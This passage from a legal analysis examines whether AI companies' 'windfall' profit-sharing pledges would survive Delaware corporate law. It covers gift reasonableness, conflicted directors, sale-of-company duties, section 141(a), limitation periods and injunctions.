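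Saudi Aramco is no longer the only company with profits in the schedule's 1% band. Alphabet's pre-tax profits were about $120 billion in 2024, and Microsoft's were about $124 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, both slightly more than 0.1% of gross world product. Each would have owed somewhat less than $100 million under the schedule, which is trivial for companies of that size. They would still need profits roughly nine times as large to reach the 20% band.

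### The comparison with stock options

O'Keefe and colleagues support their view of cost with an analogy to Mark Zuckerberg's stock options. In 2005, the year investors valued all of Facebook at $100 million, the company granted him options with an exercise price of six cents a share. He exercised them in 2012 and 2013, paying $7.2 million for 120 million shares and gaining more than $5.3 billion before tax. The grant was sensible when the board made it, even though it looks in hindsight like absurd pay for running a small startup, because the options would be worth a fortune only if the company was too.

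Like the options, the pledge costs nothing if the company fails, and the shareholders are already very rich by the time it costs them much. The analogy is therefore a good answer to the objection that a huge eventual payout proves the original decision was wrong.

The comparison to Facebook's options is less useful for defending a gift. The options bought Zuckerberg's work and gave him a reason to make the shares more valuable, so under Allen's test the company received substantial consideration. The distributor of windfall money does nothing to produce the windfall. If the pledge persuades scarce researchers to join for less pay, it works a little like compensation, but the company would need some evidence of that. Option grants can also be challenged, as *Tyson* shows.

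The analogy also counts against measuring a pledge in expected dollars. Investors asked to approve stock options want to know what percentage of the company they are giving up. They would not accept a grant of 30% of the shares just because the company's likely failure made them cheap. Zuckerberg's 120 million shares came to about 5% of Facebook's stock at the end of 2012. By the same measure, the pledge in the example above gives 7.8% of the company to someone who won't work there.

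### Which denominator a court would use

No known Delaware decision applies the reasonableness test to a gift whose size depends on future success. In *Theodora* and *Kahn*, the boards knew roughly how much they were giving away, so the courts could compare the amount with a recent year's income. A court reviewing a pledge would have to choose what to compare it with, and that choice could decide the case.

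Current income is the most familiar measure, but it would have the odd effect of ruling out only the companies best placed to sign early. An expected cost of $1.08 billion is about 1% of a year's pre-tax profits at Alphabet or Microsoft. A startup that spends more than it earns has no taxable income, so any gift would exceed 10% of it.

Past corporate giving is another possible benchmark. Occidental's lawyers compared the museum with other companies' donations in a 96-page memorandum to the board, and the comparison with Gilead is similar. Such comparisons give directors useful background but are little help in judging whether their own company can afford the gift, since a donation that is modest for Gilead could ruin a smaller firm.

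Some precedent supports considering a company's overall wealth. The trial judge in *Kahn* considered Occidental's income and net worth, as well as the gift's tax benefits. New Jersey went further with a 1950 statute that barred gifts above 1% of a company's capital and surplus unless shareholders approved, according to the opinion in Open Casebook's *The Role of Corporations in Society* (2024). Capital and surplus are accounting figures, and an AI company's books would omit most of what makes it valuable, so a court would probably need expert evidence of market value instead.

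Market value seems the best measure for a pledge, because it values the cost and the company on the same day and under the same assumptions about the future. It is also fairly favorable to the pledge. It is ordinary for a company to give away 1% of its profits every year, which amounts to about 1% of its value over time, so a pledge that costs 1% of the company's value looks normal. A pledge that costs 7.8% is several times more generous than usual, but it is still under the 10% guide if a judge is willing to apply a rule about annual income to the value of the whole company.

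A skeptical judge might object that ordinary donors decide each year whether to give again, while the pledging board commits the company's future giving all at once. If the shares trade at 25 times annual earnings, 7.8% of the company's value is nearly two years of profits, and even 1% is a quarter of a year's. Seen as a single gift made at signing, such a pledge is larger than Occidental's museum gift.

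## Conflicted directors, a sale of the company and later challenges

A court would defer to the board only if enough of the directors who approved the pledge had nothing personal at stake. A director is "interested" if they are on both sides of a deal or stand to gain materially from it. A director who has no such stake can still lack independence if a job, a debt or a close friendship ties them to someone who does.

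A director has the clearest conflict when the recipient pays their salary. In *In re Oracle* (2003), the software company Oracle had asked two directors, both Stanford professors, to decide whether it should pursue insider-trading claims against its chief executive, Larry Ellison, and others. Some of the accused were major donors to Stanford, and one taught there. The Court of Chancery held that the professors had failed to prove their independence, even though nobody suggested they had taken money. O'Keefe and colleagues infer that a director who works for a charity would lose the protection of the business judgment rule when voting for a corporate gift to it. The inference seems right, because voting to give money to one's own employer is a more direct conflict than judging one of its donors.

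An unpaid seat on the charity's board is a less serious conflict. O'Keefe and colleagues, citing *SEPTA v. Volgenau* (2013), write that courts have not found that directors benefit personally when money goes to a charity on whose board they sit. That makes sense for ordinary donations, but the distributor of windfall money is also the other party to a contract. Someone on both boards would have a duty to the company to promise cautiously and a duty to the distributor to get as much as possible. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983) that a person with two directorships owes undiluted loyalty to both companies. A director with both seats should therefore abstain from voting on a pledge.

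Wanting a good reputation is probably not a conflict of interest. Almost any popular decision makes directors look good, so treating that as a conflict would disqualify boards from making almost any gift. Older opinions left room for objections to directors' "pet charities", but corporate funding for Armand Hammer's museum, which housed his art collection, survived a challenge after a committee of other directors had approved it. A pledge that named the distributor after the founder, or guaranteed the founder a paid job running it, would be easier to challenge.

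### When the recipient controls the company

OpenAI would have a harder problem if it promised windfall payments to the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and received about 26% of its shares in the 2025 reorganization. Ignoring taxes, for every $100 the company paid, the Foundation would receive $100 and lose $26 through its shares, leaving it $74 better off at the other shareholders' expense. Courts normally apply entire fairness review when a controlling shareholder gains at the others' expense, and a gift has no fair price. If the company made the same pledge to an unrelated distributor, the Foundation would lose $26 and the other shareholders $74, in proportion to their shares, so the conflict would mostly disappear.

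Delaware has recently made such conflicts easier to cure. Its courts had applied the business judgment rule to a controlling shareholder's deal only if both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders approved it. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) describes how the *Match Group* decision had widened entire fairness review of controllers' deals and unsettled companies. In response, the legislature amended section 144 of the corporation statute in 2025. Either approval is now enough, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, unless the controller is taking the company private. When either approval is enough and has been obtained, a court can't award damages or equitable relief for breach of fiduciary duty.

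In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, decided on February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected a shareholder's argument that the amendments unconstitutionally stripped the Court of Chancery of its powers. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144’s Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026) explains the court's reasoning that the Court of Chancery can still hear fiduciary claims and that other statutes already limit the relief it can give. One of them lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness.

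The Foundation would count as a controlling stockholder under the amended statute because it has the right to choose a majority of the board. Its stake is below the one-third level at which share ownership combined with managerial power can also qualify. To use the committee route, OpenAI would need at least two directors without a material tie to the Foundation. Appointment by the Foundation would not by itself disqualify a director, but meeting this requirement could be difficult because most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect.

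The other route is a vote of the remaining shareholders. Microsoft held about 27% of the company after the reorganization, which is more than a third of the shares that would count in that vote.

Neither approval would necessarily settle whether the size of the gift is reasonable, because courts derived the reasonableness test from the statute that lets companies make donations, while section 144 deals with breaches of fiduciary duty. A well-run committee could cure the Foundation's conflict and still approve an unreasonable amount.

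### Selling a company that has signed

Directors have less freedom to be generous once they put the company up for sale. In the leading case, *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the cosmetics company Revlon had bought back a quarter of its shares to help fend off a hostile bid from Pantry Pride, paying partly in notes whose terms limited its future borrowing. The board then agreed to sell to a friendlier buyer, Forstmann Little, and to waive those limits. The notes fell in price and their holders threatened to sue.

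Forstmann offered $57.25 a share, a dollar more than Pantry Pride's bid at the time, and promised to support the value of the notes. In return it got a $25 million cancellation fee and an option to buy two Revlon divisions for $525 million if another bidder took over the company. Revlon's own banker thought the divisions were worth at least $100 million more. The option would have ended the bidding, because any rival that won would get a company that had sold two of its best businesses at a discount.

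The Delaware Supreme Court upheld an order blocking the option and the fee. It held that once the sale of Revlon became inevitable, the directors' job was to get the best price for shareholders. The board could not give up a better price to give noteholders more than their contract already provided. Before an auction, directors may consider other groups' interests if this also brings some benefit to shareholders, but they may not do so when choosing among active bidders for control.

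How this affects a windfall pledge depends on when the company made it. If the company signed the pledge years before the sale, the distributor resembles a noteholder, and the directors can sell the company subject to its existing obligations. In the earlier example of a company worth $500 billion before its pledge, a buyer who took on the $39 billion cost would pay about $461 billion, and the directors could accept that price without breaching their duties.

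But they might do better by getting out of the pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors would have no good reason to sell windfall-generating assets to a company that hasn't signed, unless the buyer paid more than the assets were worth to the seller. The sale price would count as profit, so the company would owe the pledged share either way. Their example assumes that the company owes two thirds of the value whether it sells the assets or keeps them.

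Fiduciary duty could push directors towards an early sale, which O'Keefe and colleagues expect it to prevent, because the pledge's schedule would take much less of a company's price today than of its profits after a windfall. If the company in the example sold its assets for $500 billion, it would owe 1% of the amount above roughly $116 billion, or about $3.8 billion. Its shareholders would avoid about $35 billion of the pledge's cost. Corporate tax on a cash sale could wipe out that saving, but the parties might avoid the tax by exchanging the assets for the buyer's stock. The pledge needs a clause that forbids the transfer unless the buyer takes over the obligation.

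A board would have much more trouble defending a new pledge it signed during an auction. The pledge would lower the bids and benefit an outsider, as the promise to Revlon's noteholders did. It would also look like a way to drive off an unwanted bidder, which would bring enhanced scrutiny even if the company wasn't for sale. The benefits in recruitment and goodwill would do little to justify the pledge to shareholders about to be cashed out, since they would no longer own the company when those benefits arrived.

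A board might also prefer a lower bid because the buyer promises to honor the pledge. Suppose one bidder offers $460 billion and will take on the pledge, while another offers $490 billion for the assets alone. If the contract allows both deals, a conventional corporation's board probably violates *Revlon* by taking the lower offer for the distributor's sake. If the contract forbids the second deal, accepting the higher bid would bring a lawsuit, and directors can subtract its likely cost when comparing the offers.

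Public benefit corporation status should loosen this duty. The directors could take the lower bid if they had honestly balanced the company's public benefit against the $30 billion. No court is known to have decided how much the status loosens the duty in an auction, and shareholders could still vote the deal down.

### Paying the distributor in shares

A pledge can also raise a *Revlon* problem when no one is buying the company. Investors may prefer to fund a rival that hasn't promised away part of its profits, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company could give the distributor contingent convertible bonds, which turn into shares if a windfall arrives. The company could then raise money by selling new preferred shares that rank ahead of the distributor's. But if the bonds converted into a controlling stake, the company would in effect have agreed to hand over control, and O'Keefe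 and colleagues expect a court to apply enhanced scrutiny.

An existing controlling shareholder would have more freedom, since Delaware generally lets controllers sell their own shares as they like. But controllers may not knowingly sell to a "looter", and O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a charity planning to take assets out of the company might count as one. They know of no case on such a contingent transfer.

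The proposed solution is to give the distributor nonvoting shares or a minority stake, or to pay it through interest on the bonds. Any of these should avoid the problem. Nonvoting shares are the safest choice for a large pledge because the distributor can receive most of the economic value without controlling the board, though creating them may require a charter amendment.

### Tying the hands of future boards

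Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute puts the board in charge of the company's business, except where the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. A windfall pledge might bind directors who take office decades after the signing, so a shareholder could argue that the board that signed it had restricted powers that belonged to its successors.

A recent case involving the investment bank Moelis & Company tested that argument. The day before its shares began trading in 2014, the company signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, that required the board to get his consent before taking eighteen categories of action. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Laster (2024) held that the consent requirement violated section 141(a). He applied an older test, under which a governance restriction is invalid if it substantially removes directors'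 duty to use their own best judgment on management matters.

The company replied that every contract limits a board. A company with an exclusive supplier can't buy elsewhere, and lenders often restrict dividends. Laster answered that judges can tell an ordinary commercial contract from an arrangement for running the company. The Moelis agreement was with the founder and his entities, mostly bound the board itself, had no underlying commercial deal, and lasted indefinitely, with no way for the board to end it.

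A promise to pay money to an outside distributor looks more like a debt than like Ken Moelis's veto, since the board would remain free to run the business and the company would owe money afterwards. It looks less like a commercial contract if the distributor gives nothing in return and the pledge never expires. The clauses meant to prevent evasion carry the greatest risk. Lenders commonly require anyone who buys the borrower to take over its obligations, so a similar clause in a pledge should be safe. But a distributor that could veto mergers, new shares and changes of business would have powers much like Moelis's.

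On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling because the shareholder had sued too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The court did not decide whether the agreement violated section 141(a). It held that the agreement was at most "voidable", meaning effective unless someone successfully challenged it in time, because the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter. Delay would not have barred a challenge to a "void" agreement.

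The legislature had meanwhile added section 122(18), which lets companies make governance agreements of this kind with current or prospective shareholders. The section would not help a distributor that never owns shares, though one paid in stock might be able to use it.

The distinction between void and voidable could matter a great deal for a pledge. In *Michelson v. Duncan* (1979), the Delaware Supreme Court classed gifts and waste of corporate assets as void. Taken literally, that would let a shareholder attack a donation decades later. But Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, reads the *Moelis* appeal as creating a new test of whether the company could have reached the same result by any means the corporation statute permits. Delaware companies have express power to donate, and a charter can narrow the pursuit of profit, so most pledges should pass. A transfer so large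 and pointless that it amounted to waste is less certain to pass.

### How long shareholders have to sue

O'Keefe and colleagues say shareholders would have three years from signing to challenge a pledge, but fiduciary claims have no fixed deadline. The Court of Chancery applies laches, which bars a claim after unreasonable and harmful delay, and normally uses the three-year limit for comparable legal claims as a guide.

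They rely on *Kahn v. Seaboard Corp.*, which involved a 1986 contract to charter seven ships for ten years. Shareholders claimed that the company's controllers had arranged the contract to benefit themselves, but they didn't sue until 1990. They argued that each payment under the contract continued the wrong. The court held instead that any wrong happened when the company became legally bound.

The *Moelis* appeal makes this argument considerably stronger than it was in 2020. The shareholder sued nine years after the company disclosed the agreement and argued that the violation was continuing. According to Hoggatt and colleagues, the Supreme Court replied that the company had signed at a distinct point in time and that the agreement merely had "ongoing effects". It also helps that a shareholder bringing a derivative suit must generally have owned shares when the company made the challenged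 decision, so someone who buys shares after the windfall usually can't sue over the original signing.

The three-year limit best protects a pledge that was openly disclosed. Courts can extend the limit when directors conceal a wrong, so a startup that kept its pledge secret until it went public might face a suit long after signing. A later decision can also start a new three-year period. If the board amends the pledge to raise the rates, or pays more than the contract requires, shareholders can challenge that decision even though it is too late to challenge the original pledge.

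Under *Seaboard*, shareholders can meet this deadline without waiting for large losses, by suing promptly to cancel the contract and asking for nominal damages. They would have to prove that signing was a breach on the facts the directors knew then. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that a court would not block a pledge at signing because the harm is still speculative. If so, shareholders without this option might always be too early or too late.

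### Whether a court would stop the payments

To block the payments permanently, a shareholder who sues in time and proves a breach must also show that money damages would not repair the harm and that an injunction would do more good than harm. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a threatened breach of fiduciary duty probably satisfies the first requirement automatically. They rely on the second, arguing that courts almost never take away an innocent party's contract rights.

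The main example is *In re El Paso Corp. Shareholder Litigation* (2012), over the sale of the energy company El Paso to Kinder Morgan. El Paso's chief executive had negotiated the sale while privately hoping to buy part of the business from Kinder Morgan. The court thought the shareholders would probably prove a breach of fiduciary duty, but it refused to intervene. The shareholders wanted El Paso to be free to look for better offers, in violation of the merger agreement, while Kinder Morgan stayed bound to buy if none appeared. The judge considered this unfair to Kinder Morgan, which had never agreed to those terms.

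The case gives the distributor less security than O'Keefe and colleagues suggest. The lopsided order the shareholders requested was part of the problem in *El Paso*, and no rival bidder was waiting. In *Revlon*, the court blocked Forstmann's option and fee despite its contract rights, partly because Forstmann had helped design both to keep out competing bids. A distributor that the company's founders control, or that negotiated with directors it knew had a conflict, could be in Forstmann's position.

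Kinder Morgan had also promised to pay for what it was getting. The traditional protection for innocent parties is strongest for good-faith buyers, and a charity that has given nothing in return for a pledge is not a buyer. A distributor would be safer if it had taken on real duties, hired staff and started programs in reliance on the pledge, because it would then stand to lose much more than an expected gift if a court granted an injunction.

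### If signing is lawful but paying would be a breach

O'Keefe and colleagues point out in a footnote that directors may lawfully sign a pledge because it costs little in expectation, but that a board that decided to give away $488 billion after a windfall would almost certainly breach its duties. The directors in office at that point might seem to have to break either the contract or the law. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that a pledge that was lawful to sign must be lawful to perform.

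They are right, because the company already owes the money. The later board isn't deciding whether to make a gift, and if it refused to pay, the distributor could sue for the same amount plus interest. Directors who repay an expensive loan likewise don't have to show that borrowing the money turned out well. The court in *Seaboard* said that payments under a contract nobody has cancelled are "legal obligations, not wrongs".

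One line of Delaware authority supports the opposite conclusion. In *Paramount v. QVC* (1994), the Delaware Supreme Court said that a contract is unenforceable to the extent that it requires directors to violate their fiduciary duties. But *QVC* concerned terms that stopped a board from considering a better offer during a sale of control. If the same principle made every contract unenforceable once it became costly, no one could safely lend to a Delaware corporation.

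The answer depends on the company owing the money. If the pledge lets the company withdraw, or a court has held it unenforceable, the later directors can choose whether to pay. Paying $200 billion would then be a new gift, and they couldn't defend it by pointing to the low odds of a windfall when their predecessors signed the pledge.
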